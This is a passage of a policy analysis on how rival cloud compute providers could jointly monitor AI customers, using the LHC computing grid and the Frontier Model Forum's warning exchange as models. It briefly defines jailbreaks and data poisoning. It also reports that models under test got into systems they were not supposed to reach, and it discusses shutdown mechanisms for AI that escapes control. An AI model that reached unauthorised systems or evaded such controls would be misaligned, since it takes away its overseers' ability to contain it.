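Larger groups could be stable if providers look ahead. In a federation of eight, each member gains 5. A provider that leaves expects 7 if it assumes that the other seven will stay. But they face the same temptation, and membership could drop to four. The first to leave would then gain only 4, less than the 5 it had as a member, so a provider that foresees this will stay. Finus calls this farsighted stability. It seems to describe large companies with strategy departments fairly well, although each must guess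 correctly what the others will do.

In the example, a provider also either monitors or doesn't, and the value of monitoring is known. In practice, a provider can monitor badly, and nobody knows how many disasters joint oversight would prevent. Burger and Kolstad found that participants contributed less when the return was uncertain. A provider knows roughly what its compliance staff will cost next year, but the benefit is a small change in the probability of an event that may never happen. The people at a provider who would pay for the monitoring also may not be the ones who worry about disasters.

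Barrett's theory concerns states, but Barrett notes that companies, unlike states, can sign contracts that courts will enforce. A contract could make it much safer to rely on a member's promise to monitor, which a memorandum of understanding usually could not do. Contracts would help less with providers that never sign, because the coalition of four is already based on the assumption that every member keeps its word.

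## How do scientific computing grids run shared monitoring with separate budgets?

The Worldwide LHC Computing Grid (WLCG) stores and analyses data from the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva. It is a large grid, a group of separately owned computing centres that accept each other's users through common software. Physicists have run it under memoranda of understanding for about twenty years. Each centre buys its own machines and pays its own staff, but all of them report how much computing they delivered and how reliably they ran.

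In a strategy paper from around 2023, WLCG counted 165 sites in 42 countries, with more than a million processor cores, under 66 memoranda. *WLCG status and news* (Campana, 2024) listed 164 sites and 65 memoranda for October 2024. The site count is not far below the 209 AI clouds that SemiAnalysis tracks, so the number of providers alone does not rule out shared monitoring.

The sites form three tiers. Tier-0, CERN's data centre, records the raw data. Tier-1 centres are large national facilities that keep backup copies on tape and have staff on call day and night. Tier-2 centres, many of them at universities, run simulations and analysis. The users are the accelerator's four main experiments, ALICE, ATLAS, CMS and LHCb, each a large international collaboration of physicists.

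### From signature to first report

Each funding agency signs the same text with CERN, so 65 signatories need 65 documents. Signing with one another instead would take 2,080. Article 1, which appears in Law Insider's *Common use of PARTIES TO THIS MOU Clause in Contracts*, also lets several institutions group their machines and count as one member. An earlier draft, LCG's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2004), required a centre too small to meet the minimum on its own to join such a group. Small AI clouds could form similar groups and share one compliance team.

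A new centre starts by asking one or more experiments what computing they need. Under WLCG's *New MoU Preparation* (2024), it then names a representative for the Collaboration Board, where all members sit, and an official from its funding agency for the Computing Resources Review Board, where the funders meet every April and October. It also states how much processing power and disk space it offers for the year starting in April, and how much it hopes to offer the year after. According to WLCG's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the centre appears in the monitoring tools, accounts and reliability reports as soon as both sides have signed.

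The centre also accepts minimum service levels, which differ by tier. The table gives one example from each of the lists that CERN publishes.

| | Tier-0 (CERN) | Tier-1 | Tier-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example of a task | Recording raw data | Accepting raw data from CERN | Analysis by physicists |
| Longest delay in responding to a failure | 4 hours | 12 hours | 2 hours in prime time, 72 hours otherwise |
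| Average availability over a year | 99% while the accelerator runs | 99% while the accelerator runs | 95% |

After that, the funding agencies renew their pledges once a year in a shared database. WLCG set a deadline of 14 September 2026 for the 2027 pledges. An agency's pledge to an experiment is normally proportional to the number of the experiment's authors who work at the agency's institutes. WLCG treats this as a guideline that it is "not entitled to enforce", although the experiments can have stricter agreements of their own. WLCG used to check each year whether agencies were giving their share. It stopped during the accelerator's first run, which ended in 2013, and has since proposed to start again.

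### Counting what each site delivered

An hour on a new processor is worth more than an hour on an old one, so the grid needs a common unit before it can add up contributions. Compute providers have the same problem with utilisation and precision. The physicists' solution is a benchmark called HEPScore23, which rates processors by how fast they run samples of the experiments' own software. A site's contribution is then

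**cores × benchmark score per core × hours**

A monthly report by ALICE-USA (2025), the American branch of the ALICE experiment, gives figures for comparing a centre's recorded computing with what it promised. Oak Ridge National Laboratory had promised 58,400 benchmark units, or 42.0 million unit-hours over the 720 hours of September 2025. ALICE-USA reports that WLCG's accounts showed 3.0 million core-hours at Oak Ridge. At 11.5 units per core, this is 34.5 million unit-hours, or 82% of the promised amount.

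ALICE also keeps its own count, by which the same centre reached only 65%. At Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, the gap was larger and in the opposite direction, with WLCG's accounts showing 30% of the promised amount and ALICE's monitor showing about 142%. Together, the two laboratories delivered 67% of their obligation by one count and 88% by the other. A gap as wide as Berkeley's probably means some work was never recorded in the official accounts.

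These institutions are friendly, have no obvious reason to deceive anyone, and have had two decades to get their figures right. The early figures were much worse. In the WLCG's *Minutes of the 1st Collaboration Board Meeting* (2006), the project leader reported that many sites' accounts showed far fewer processors in use than the sites had declared. Some sites sent figures only once a month. Others counted only jobs that arrived through the grid and left out work by their local physicists, and the board agreed that sites should report both. Similar problems remained in November 2024, when the WLCG was investigating inaccurate processor figures from some American sites (WLCG, 2024). The grid is now replacing its accounting software.

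A federation of compute providers should expect its first joint totals to be wrong too, perhaps by more than the factor of two that different assumptions about precision can produce. It would also lack one of the grid's best safeguards, a user who keeps a separate count and wants all the computing it was promised. The discrepancies at Oak Ridge and Berkeley are visible because the grid has such a user. An AI developer hoping to stay below a compute threshold would not want to point out that its provider's figure was too low.

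### Testing whether a site works

Availability is easier to verify than usage because outsiders can test it. EGI, a federation of mostly European computing centres that includes many LHC sites, sends small automatic jobs to its members and publishes the results. On the morning of 15 November 2026, for instance, these jobs checked whether ordinary programming tools were installed and working at centres in the Netherlands, Britain and Romania.

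Zilaskos and Ferrari (2011), in *Resource Centre Operational Level Agreement*, set out how the results become a score. A site counts as available only if every type of service in the test works, though one broken server does no harm if another of the same type is running. Leaving aside hours for which there is no data, the two published measures are

**availability = hours working / all hours**

**reliability = hours working / (all hours − announced downtime)**

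In November 2025, for example, EGI recorded 91.11% availability and 100% reliability for a storage service at Britain's Rutherford Appleton Laboratory. The service was therefore down for about 64 of the month's 720 hours, and the laboratory had announced all of that downtime in advance. With both figures, a site doesn't look careless for doing planned maintenance, but it can't hide long closures by announcing them.

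GridPP (2014), the British part of the LHC grid, reported that its Tier-1 centre's availability rose from 92% in 2009 to 99.5% in 2013. Publishing the monitoring results may have contributed to this improvement, though better software and more experience surely also helped.

### Who examines the figures

The LHC grid also has outside experts who question the users' demands. The Computing Resources Scrutiny Group had eleven members in 2024, most of them from countries that fund the grid. Allton, Christakoglou and colleagues (2024) describe a review of each experiment's computing use in 2023, expected use in 2024 and request for 2025. The group advises the Computing Resources Review Board, where the funders sit, and CERN lists the group's reports among the board's public documents.

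Its advice can lead to cuts. In spring 2026, according to WLCG, the group left the requests of ATLAS and LHCb unchanged but proposed reductions for CMS and ALICE, mostly in disk space and on the order of 10 petabytes (10 million gigabytes). The funders have an interest in this work because every request the group trims saves them money, but they don't have the same interest in finding out that one of their own centres has delivered too little.

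### What happens when a site falls short

EGI has the clearest rule. In the 2011 draft by Zilaskos and Ferrari, a site had to be at least 70% available and 75% reliable each month. It had to explain any lapse, and a site below 50% availability for three months in a row became eligible for suspension. EGI's *SLM RC OLA Service Levels* sets higher minimums of 80% availability and 85% reliability. Starting with lower minimums probably made it easier for EGI to bring in weaker sites.

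The LHC grid relies more on discussion, and its 2004 draft includes no fines. Under that draft, the members first deal with a default among themselves and then take it to the funders' review board. If the missing capacity matters, the board can look for a replacement elsewhere or ask the experiments to scale down their plans.

This process can be very slow. Campana reported in September 2024 that WLCG had only recently begun to deal with members that had signed a memorandum and then done nothing for many years. Serbia signed in December 2023, and CERN's *Serbia joins the Worldwide LHC Computing Grid* presented the signature as a decisive step towards Tier-1 status. In mid-2026 WLCG noted that CMS, the experiment Serbia was meant to serve, had reported no recent contact with the country, and that Serbia had missed the latest oversight meeting. WLCG asked for a written report, which described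 some improvements and a change of management.

In the repeated game of the previous section, members had to notice a cheat quickly. The grid's tests would detect a failing site within hours, yet an idle member can keep its status for years. Physicists can tolerate this delay because an idle site leaves the others with the same data and a little more work. But if a compute provider stopped checking its customers, dangerous customers could start using it at once.

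Much of the enforcement seems to come from fear of embarrassment. When the British centre faced possible budget cuts in 2014, GridPP warned that closing it would be "hugely damaging" to the reputation of its funding agency, which had promised CERN a service for the life of the accelerator. GridPP was defending its own budget, so it had a strong reason to exaggerate. But the episode shows how a promise without legal force can be useful inside an organisation. The engineers could tell their own funder that with 15 staff instead of about 19 they might break an international commitment, and a safety team at a cloud company could use a memorandum in the same way.

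Leaving the grid is also difficult, because a Tier-1 centre has to give a year's notice and find another site to take over the data it stores. A compute provider stores no comparable data for the other members of a federation, so it could probably leave much more easily.

### Boards, votes and annexes

Every member of the LHC grid has one vote on the Collaboration Board, which sets the general direction. A smaller Overview Board supervises the grid and settles conflicts. The Management Board runs the work and tries to reach consensus. If it can't, the project leader decides after hearing the board's advice, according to WLCG's *MB roles*.

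The founders created a Grid Deployment Board for technical questions, with one vote for each country, however many centres it had, and one for each experiment. The voting rule may have mattered less than it seems, because by February 2006 the board had voted only once, to elect its chair. In 2024 the members agreed to set up a closed technical board, along with an open forum because they had found the older board's open discussions useful.

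The main body of the memorandum has hardly changed. Jones (2022), in *WLCG MoU Annexes*, called it almost a "sacred text", because any change would mean asking every party to sign again. A country whose government had changed, or whose science budget was under pressure, might not sign a second time. Everything that has to change, including the list of members, the pledges, the minimum service levels and the rules of the committees, is therefore in eleven annexes, and the Collaboration Board can approve new versions of them without collecting signatures.

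The members were supposed to review the annexes every year, but they let about twenty years of changes pile up. *Collaboration Board Meeting Minutes* (Meinhard, 2024) records how they cleared the backlog. Four annexes were obsolete, including a timetable for 2006 to 2008, but the board could not delete them because the main text refers to them. It marked them "in abeyance" instead. The repaired system seems to be working, since WLCG's *Sample MoU* (2026) includes a list of Tier-1 centres dated June 2026.

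A compute federation would need this division even more, since its technical assumptions would go out of date much faster. The main text could set out the duty to keep records and warn other members, and the annexes the compute threshold, the assumed utilisation and the confidence level for a classifier's flags. But if the annexes are easy to change, a majority can alter what members have to do. A company's lawyers would presumably want to know how much the numbers could change before the company had to agree again.

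The memorandum is almost certainly not enforceable in court, although WLCG describes it as a legal framework. The preamble of the 2004 draft states that the text is not legally binding. Under the same draft, disputes go to negotiation and then, between funding agencies, to arbitration through the president of CERN's governing council. A related CERN agreement on the running costs of the particle detectors takes the same approach. The French branch of EGEE, a series of EU-funded projects that built much of Europe's early grid, renamed its service agreement a "memorandum of understanding" to make the lack of legal obligation clearer.

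### Three other ways to organise a federation

EGI took over from EGEE in 2010 and is more centralised than the LHC grid. Its members, mainly national grid organisations and international research institutes, sit on a council. The EGI Foundation coordinates operations, user support and strategy, and is funded by the members and by European research projects. According to EGI's *CERN Impact Report 2025* (2026), CERN's membership fee for 2024 was 86,250 euros, roughly the cost of employing one engineer for a year.

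The EGI Foundation has its own revenue and staff, which makes it more than a secretariat, but it is not a central manager because it cannot tell a site what to buy or whose work to run. EGI's strongest sanction is to remove a site from the shared infrastructure. A similar arrangement could suit compute providers that want professional staff to run the tests, although they would have to agree on who pays the staff.

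The OSG Consortium in the United States, formerly the Open Science Grid, relies on federal research grants. Universities and national laboratories contribute their own machines and decide which outside users to accept. A council represents the members. The National Science Foundation largely funds the central staff who maintain the software and accounts. Sites get help without paying a fee, but the shared services depend on continued grant funding.

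The European Open Science Cloud (EOSC), which aims to connect Europe's research data and services, is the newest of these federations and has the loosest agreement. The EOSC Association's 2025 *Memorandum of Understanding on Preparing Operational Integration within the Envisaged EOSC Federation* creates no enforceable rights or obligations. Members bear their own costs, decide by consensus and may leave at any time, "ideally" with two months' notice. The association is the secretariat. The arrangement started once the association and five member organisations had signed. Others can attend as guests for up to a year, then must sign or withdraw.

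Cloud companies could easily accept these terms, and a cautious one could use the guest period to see how meetings work. The confidentiality clause would be too weak, however, because each member handles the others' private information under its own policies, with no enforceable duty. That may be enough for discussing software standards, but hardly for handling a list of a competitor's largest customers. The signatories also treat the memorandum as temporary, until they have a binding agreement. In June 2026, the EOSC Association's *Rules of Procedure* (2026) assigned a working group of the members' legal officers to coordinate the members' position on legal questions.

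The text also leaves the most important decisions to a three-part body of the European Commission, national representatives and the association. This body decides who may join and what policies apply to everyone, so the members' consensus covers only a limited set of questions.

### Shared security

A stolen password at one university can give an attacker access to machines in dozens of countries, so grid sites have had to cooperate on security more closely than on anything else. They accept common policies when they join, name a security contact, and keep logs so that investigators can trace a job to the person who sent it.

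They also recognise each other's users. A physicist traditionally proves their identity with a digital certificate, a file that an approved organisation issues after checking who the person is. The Interoperable Global Trust Federation (IGTF), founded in 2005, sets common standards for these organisations, and their representatives review one another's procedures. This lets a site in Japan accept a certificate from Portugal without investigating the issuer.

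Many researchers now log in through their university instead. Sirtfi, a framework from 2015, covers what happens when one of those accounts is stolen. A university declares that it meets basic requirements, such as keeping records, fixing known software flaws and helping other organisations during an incident. Universities assess themselves, so the declaration proves little, but it gives investigators a contact at the university.

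When an attack happens, security teams at EGI and OSG coordinate the response with the affected sites. WLCG's security officer can require members to act, which is the closest the LHC grid comes to a central order. EGI's team typically gives sites about a week to deal with a critical software flaw and can suspend those that don't. It also distributes a list of suspended users that sites can apply automatically, so an attacker who loses access at one site can lose it at many others within hours.

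Compute providers would gain a lot from a similar list, but the grid's version works because a user has the same identity everywhere. Physicists accept this because one certificate gives them access to more machines. A customer splitting work among several clouds wants separate identities and may use a different company name at each one. Providers could copy the IGTF's method by agreeing on what a proper know-your-customer check includes and reviewing each other's checks. They would still have to find out who owns each company, which a physics laboratory rarely needs to do.

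### How much does CERN hold the grid together?

The LHC grid has no central management by the definition used so far, because nobody can order a member to buy computers or spend more on staff. But CERN has influence over nearly every part of it. CERN's Director General appoints the project leader, who decides when the Management Board cannot. A senior CERN official chairs the funders' review board, and CERN staff prepare the memoranda, update the annexes and write the minutes. In 2024 many members wanted a more open procedure for choosing the project leader but settled for earlier consultation.

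Grants have paid for some of the rest. At the first Collaboration Board meeting in 2006, the German Tier-1 centre reported that EGEE funded eight of its staff. The French centre could not say how it would pay for enough staff after 2007 without more EGEE funding. An EU project, which WLCG (2026) expects to run from September 2026 to 2029, also supports the current replacement of the accounting software. Budgets are thus separate for the machines but only partly separate for the people and software that connect them.

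The grid has also had trouble with shared work that nobody counts. In the 2004 draft, members were to do "a fair and equitable share of common tasks", and one drafter asked in the margin whether such tasks existed and how to divide them fairly. Twenty years later, WLCG still depended on software that member institutes developed without any formal agreement or recognition, and it noted that staff time for operations had fallen in recent years. By contrast, computing capacity, which has a yearly pledge and a published total, has grown by roughly 15% a year on flat budgets. A compute federation would do well to record the staff time members spend on shared tools and investigations, or that time may decline too.

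Still, members seem to contribute more for the research than for CERN's money and staff. CERN has the only accelerator of its kind, and a country's physicists need computing power to study its data. The experiments also credit members in their publications. NordForsk's *Nordic WLCG Tier 1 facility Annual report 2025* counts 185 ALICE papers and 252 ATLAS papers from that year that acknowledge the Nordic countries' shared centre. These strong club benefits, in the sense of the previous section, help explain why such a large group has lasted without much punishment. Compute providers have no equivalent of the accelerator. Warnings about bad customers would be worth something to them, but probably much less than access to the data was worth to a physics institute.

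### What compute providers could copy

The grid's monitoring mostly checks whether members delivered the computing they promised to people whom everyone wants to help. AI oversight would check what paying customers are doing, on behalf of a public that is not party to the contract, so the incentives to lie would be different. A grid site that wanted to cheat would exaggerate its contribution, and the scientists waiting for its results would probably notice. A compute provider would be more tempted to report too little, and its customer might prefer that.

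The grids' practice of publishing performance data openly would not transfer either. Physicists can look up how a rival centre performed last month, and that centre usually risks only some embarrassment, whereas a cloud company could lose customers to its competitors. The federation could publish whether each member filed its report on time and passed its tests, but the customer data would need much stronger protection than any of these grids offers.

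An automatic test can run a small job to show within minutes that a server works, but it cannot show whether a sales team would question a suspicious customer who wants 20,000 chips. Members would have to test that with the fictitious applications suggested in the previous section, each of which would take days of somebody's time. They might manage a few per provider each year, whereas a grid site can receive hundreds of tests in a day. With so few results, a single failure would be weak evidence of whether a provider was negligent or unlucky.

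Other practices could transfer almost unchanged. Providers could adopt one standard text with changeable annexes, start measuring members on the day they join, and agree on a common unit of computing before adding up their totals. They could also let small companies join as a group, and raise the minimum standards once most members can meet them. The security arrangements are probably the best place to start, because cloud companies already face the same attackers and would benefit from each other's warnings even if no AI rule existed. A list of emergency contacts and a shared procedure for stolen accounts would cost little, and would let the companies practise working together before they had to discuss their customers.

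## What do AI and cloud companies already share with each other?

The physics grids cooperate most closely on security, and the largest AI companies have started there too. Since March 2025, six of them have had an agreement to exchange confidential warnings through the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined later. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also run the three largest clouds, so the Forum already includes some of the companies that a compute federation would need most.

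### What the Forum's members exchange

All six members are party to the agreement, according to Meserole (2026), in *Testimony of Chris Meserole*, who directs the Forum and was addressing a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives. The agreement covers three categories of information, which appear in Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*:

- **Vulnerabilities** are flaws that let someone get around a model's protections. Examples include jailbreaks, which are prompts that make a model ignore its safety rules, and data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful examples in the training data.
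- **Threats** are attempts to get into a model without permission or to manipulate it. Members can share details of likely attackers and their methods.
- **Capabilities of concern** are abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping to make biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting without human control.

Members of the Frontier Model Forum may use shared information only for agreed purposes. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine, including testing models, improving safeguards and preparing for incidents. A company that hears about a flaw in a rival's model can check its own model for the same flaw, but it can't use the information to win over the rival's customers. Compute providers would need a similar rule for customer records. It would be harder to enforce, because a sales team can call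 a rival's largest customer without explaining where it got the name.

The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, reports that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. The Forum had also used its information-sharing agreement to develop guidance and test data for "dual-use" prompts, which could come from a legitimate researcher or from someone planning an attack.

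The Forum reports that the exchange has helped members make their models safer, which is plausible. But the update does not include the number of warnings, each member's share of them, or an example of an attack that a warning stopped. The LHC grid publishes what each site delivered, and even those figures turned out to be very inaccurate. Outsiders have much less information about the Forum's exchange, and the Forum depends on the companies whose results it vouches for.

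The agreement also does not seem to require sharing. The Forum calls it voluntary and has not announced a minimum contribution or a penalty for not sharing, so a member could read everyone else's warnings and offer few of its own. The others would probably notice this in a group of six, but a federation with dozens of members could not rely on them to notice.

The Forum plans to try voluntary sharing with non-member companies, starting with other frontier developers, and was still working on this in May 2026. There is a good case for wider sharing because a jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on others, but it would make membership less valuable.

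### Who pays for the Forum

Meserole describes the Forum as "industry-supported". It is registered as a 501(c)(6) organisation, the US tax category for trade associations and similar business groups, and has a policy against lobbying. Since its founding, it has allocated more than $10 million to research and evaluations in AI security. Meserole did not tell Congress its annual budget or number of staff.

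The Forum has its own money and an executive director but doesn't appear to have authority to instruct its members. Like the EGI Foundation, it falls between a secretariat and central management.

The Forum is only partial evidence that providers could cooperate without a common fund, because its members chose to pay for a shared office, lawyers and secure software. They are among the richest companies in the world, so the cost hardly matters to them. A small AI cloud company might well be less willing to pay an annual fee.

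### Why rivals cooperate against model copying

On 6 April 2026, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* reported that the three companies were using the Forum to detect adversarial distillation. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the answers of a "teacher" model, usually for much less than it would cost to build an equally good model from scratch. Companies often do this with their own models. It is adversarial when an outsider does it in breach of the model owner's terms of service. OpenAI confirmed that it was taking part, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*.

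Money is an obvious motive. An anonymous source in the same report said US officials estimate that copying costs American AI companies billions of dollars in profit a year. Most Chinese laboratories let anyone download and run their models, which makes the copies cheap competitors. In a memo to Congress, OpenAI accused the Chinese developer DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on the work of American laboratories.

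Safety is also a motive. Meserole argues that the student model acquires the teacher's capabilities without its safeguards, and that criminals can use the copy freely if its developer releases it. The two motives are hard to separate because the same companies benefit from both. Senior US officials called distillation "stealing" in July 2026. Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* observed that they seemed mainly concerned with unfair competition, and argued that national security was the better reason to act.

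Unlike a provider in the ten-provider example, a company whose model is being copied probably loses more than it would spend looking for the culprits, so it would look for them even if its rivals did nothing. The copier pays for the model's answers, but that income must be tiny compared with the sales a successful copy could take away. Sharing information makes the search easier, since someone who copies several models may use similar methods or accounts at each company.

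Providers have the opposite incentive when a compute customer is dangerous, because that customer may be one of their largest accounts and most of the harm from its model would fall on other people. The companies' cooperation against copying is therefore weak evidence that they would share records about their best customers, but better evidence that competitors can settle confidentiality and antitrust questions when they have a strong enough reason to.

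Copying may also give AI companies a reason to look at compute, because a student model still has to be trained on somebody's chips. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, said that the developer of the Chinese model Kimi K3 almost certainly used Nvidia's Blackwell chips, either smuggled into China or accessed remotely in Thailand. If the developer rented them remotely, some provider had a record of the customer. The Forum's members can compare the suspicious requests their models receive, but those requests would not reveal the rental. Companies that lose money to copying would have a commercial interest in finding out who rents the chips, which most of the public benefits of joint oversight do not give them.

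### Sharing, reporting and responding

In May 2026 the Frontier Model Forum separated three activities that people often confuse. The table gives its main distinctions.

| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it happens | Continuously, usually before any harm | After a defined event, within a set time | As soon as a company identifies an incident |
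| Who tells whom | Companies, researchers and governments tell one another | A company tells an authority | Depends on the incident |
| Purpose | Learning and prevention | Oversight | Containing the damage and recovering |
| What drives it | Trust and mutual benefit | Usually a legal duty | The affected company's own need |

The Forum limits itself to sharing information. In its slides for NIST's workshop *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), it states that it is "not involved in mandatory incident reporting". It advises governments not to let participation in a sharing scheme trigger a duty to report, because companies would then share less. Its members would surely prefer fewer duties anyway, but the argument holds for compute providers too.

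Suppose a customer rents 20,000 H100s from each of two providers, and only their combined records show that it has used more than 10^26 operations. If a law requires providers to report any customer they know to be above that threshold, comparing records creates a duty to report that neither provider had before. A provider could avoid this duty by no longer comparing records. Members could reduce this temptation by agreeing in advance which totals go to a government and requiring every member to compare records.

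The distinction also helps with false alarms. The Forum warns that if the definition of an incident is too broad, important reports get lost among the others. This would happen if providers sent a regulator every flag from a workload classifier, since many would be false. Providers could first share their flags with each other, check them against the customer's combined total, and report only those that still looked serious. Cutting off a customer would then be a response, which each provider would decide on separately.

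### Does any arrangement cover compute customers?

The Forum's agreement is about models. A member could probably share the name of a hacker who had rented chips to attack a model, since "threats" include potential attackers. But a company that has attacked nobody and rents 40,000 chips from two clouds doesn't fit any of the three categories. They don't cover how many chips a customer uses, what operations those chips perform, or why another provider turned the customer away.

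No public agreement seems to fill this gap. Companies exchange warnings about cyberattacks through older industry groups, and Meserole says the Forum's channel complements these. Many AI developers also have voluntary arrangements with the US government. In August 2026, OpenAI and more than 130 companies called for a coordinated response to security threats from AI. The call, described in Telecompaper's *OpenAI signs up 130+ partners for call for action on AI security*, did not set up any way to share information. Individual providers may still warn each other in private.

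The next organisation will probably deal with models as well. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September 2026 that it was working on a standards body with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies hoped to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight. They based the plan on FINRA, the industry body that regulates American stockbrokers. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the body would set standards for testing models and reporting incidents and would certify outside auditors, but that its enforcement powers were still undecided.

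Extending the Forum to cover compute would probably be quicker than creating a new channel. The Forum already has lawyers and secure software for exchanges between competitors, and Meserole wants policymakers to strengthen existing channels because trust takes time to build. However, the Forum credits its narrow scope for keeping members involved. Engineers who work on jailbreaks receive information about jailbreaks without having to reveal their employer's customers. Sharing customer records would require different staff and much stricter confidentiality, and a dispute over them might damage the existing exchange. A separate agreement that reused the Forum's legal templates would avoid that risk.

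### Two pledges from autumn 2026

AI companies also made two sets of public promises within six weeks of each other. In one, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, along with OpenAI's president, signed an accord with President Donald Trump at the White House on 29 September. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had already disclosed cases in which models under test got into systems they were not supposed to reach, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

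Each company that trains and deploys frontier models is to set up four layers of control. It will monitor what its models can do and how they behave, and an internal team will check that the monitoring works. An independent auditor will assess both, and a board committee will receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems. The companies also promised to meet regularly to agree on standards.

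It is less clear how firmly the companies committed themselves. Eastland, in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*, points out that the accord has no legal weight and uses the word "should" for the four layers. But its closing passage, which appears in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), commits each company to the controls whether or not the law requires them. A company that ignores them faces no penalty. The accord also doesn't settle who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply, and NDTV Profit expects this gap to shape later debate (*'Robust Internal Control'*, 2026). *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and spoke of a committee of about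 ten people to watch over it.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November, after a meeting hosted by the French president, Emmanuel Macron. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists six countries (France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain) and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, as signatories. The US Treasury Secretary joined the discussion, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

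Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) commits its signatories to a common framework for evaluating frontier models. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026) summarises the other commitments. Developers are to publish the known risks of their models, let qualified independent experts test them and build in ways to shut them down. All signatories are to improve early warnings and notices of serious incidents, including cyberattacks and loss of control over an AI system. They are also to consider a dedicated mechanism for international cooperation. Governments are to provide safe channels for whistleblowers and clarify who is liable for large-scale harm.

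Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the French government's announcement included no timetable or sanctions, and Stanciuc adds that the signatories set no shared limits on risk. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* questions how much the commitments can achieve without the United States and China.

| | Forum agreement | White House accord | Paris Call |
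|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and six others |
| Main commitment | Use shared warnings only for agreed safety purposes | Internal controls, outside audits and a board committee | Independent testing, shared alerts and ways to shut models down |
| Who checks | No outside checker announced | An auditor, but the accord does not settle who chooses it | Experts test the models, but no body checks the other promises |
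| Penalty for a breach | None announced | None | None announced |

Only OpenAI and Anthropic have joined the Forum, the accord and the Paris Call, and both rent most of their compute. Amazon belongs to the Forum but signed neither of the other two. Oracle and CoreWeave have joined none of them. Google signed the accord and Microsoft signed the Paris Call, but each signed mainly as an AI developer. A company that only rented out chips would have few duties under either text.

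The Paris Call's commitment to shared alerts is probably the most useful one for compute providers. If an AI system got out of its developer's control while running on rented chips, the provider might be the only company able to switch the machines off, so it would need to hear about the problem within minutes. The signatories have not yet decided how such alerts would work, and Microsoft is the only one of the five hyperscalers that would take part.

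The accord's outside auditors could also compare a company's own compute figures with its invoices from every cloud it uses, while they are already examining how it trains its models. That would produce the combined total that no single provider can calculate, without the providers sharing data with each other. It would only work for developers that had agreed to an audit, and a customer splitting work to avoid attention would be unlikely to agree to one.

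### When the provider is also a developer or an investor

A provider is a useful check on a developer because their interests differ. The provider wants payment for every chip-hour, and the developer doesn't want to pay for hours it never used. One of them will usually complain if the invoice is wrong, so both companies keep fairly reliable records of compute for reasons unrelated to AI safety.

This check is absent when Google trains a model on its own chips. One department may charge another, but both report to the same chief executive, and neither loses much if the figure is too low. Heim and colleagues' warning about close ties between providers and developers also applies when a provider invests in a developer. Microsoft has held a large stake in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have each invested billions of dollars in Anthropic.

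A stake in a developer can matter far more to a provider than the rental contract. Suppose a developer worth $500 billion pays a provider $2 billion a year for chips, of which $500 million is profit. If the provider also owns a tenth of the developer, and news that the developer broke a rule lowers the developer's value by 5%, the provider loses $2.5 billion, or five years' profit from the contract. These numbers are invented, but stakes in the largest AI companies are big enough for the problem to be real. A small cloud provider with no stake isn't fully independent either if it earns most of its revenue from one developer.

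The conflict can also make a provider too strict. Google rents chips to Anthropic while competing with it, and so does SpaceX, which owns xAI. A provider in that position could use its monitoring to learn when a rival is training a new model and how large the model might be. It could also flag a rival on weak evidence when that would help its own lab. Customers would have good reason to resist joint oversight run by their competitors.

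The Forum is an awkward place for compute oversight because all six of its members develop AI models. CoreWeave, Oracle and the smaller clouds would be more independent of developers, but they have less to spend on monitoring, and some depend heavily on a few customers.

The cheapest remedy is to have the staff who monitor customers work apart from the sales team and the AI laboratory, and report to a board committee like the one in the White House accord. This would help keep a rival's plans confidential. It would do less to stop a provider from protecting a partner, because the board also wants the investment to succeed.

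Members could also disclose their stakes and stay out of decisions about companies they partly own or compete with. This would be easy in a large federation. But the biggest developers rent from so many of the biggest providers that few well-informed members might be left to judge a case about OpenAI or Anthropic, and they would probably be small providers.

A fixed rule would leave less room for favouritism. If every member has to use the same formula and report any customer above a certain number of chips, a provider can't quietly decide that its partner is harmless. It could still falsify the count, but that is more serious than judging a partner leniently, and it leaves evidence in the accounts. The chip count is also hard for a customer to distort, so it suits this purpose better than a classifier's score.

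None of this produces an independent record of what a company does with its own chips. For Google and Meta, an outside auditor would have to compare the reported figures with something the company doesn't control, such as electricity bills or chip deliveries. Electricity bills are probably the better test for Google, which designs many of its own chips, because a utility measures the power and has its own reasons to do so accurately. But the bills would give only a rough upper limit on the computation at a site, and the auditor would still need the company's records to find out how much of it went into training.

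## What happened when rival companies in other industries policed themselves?

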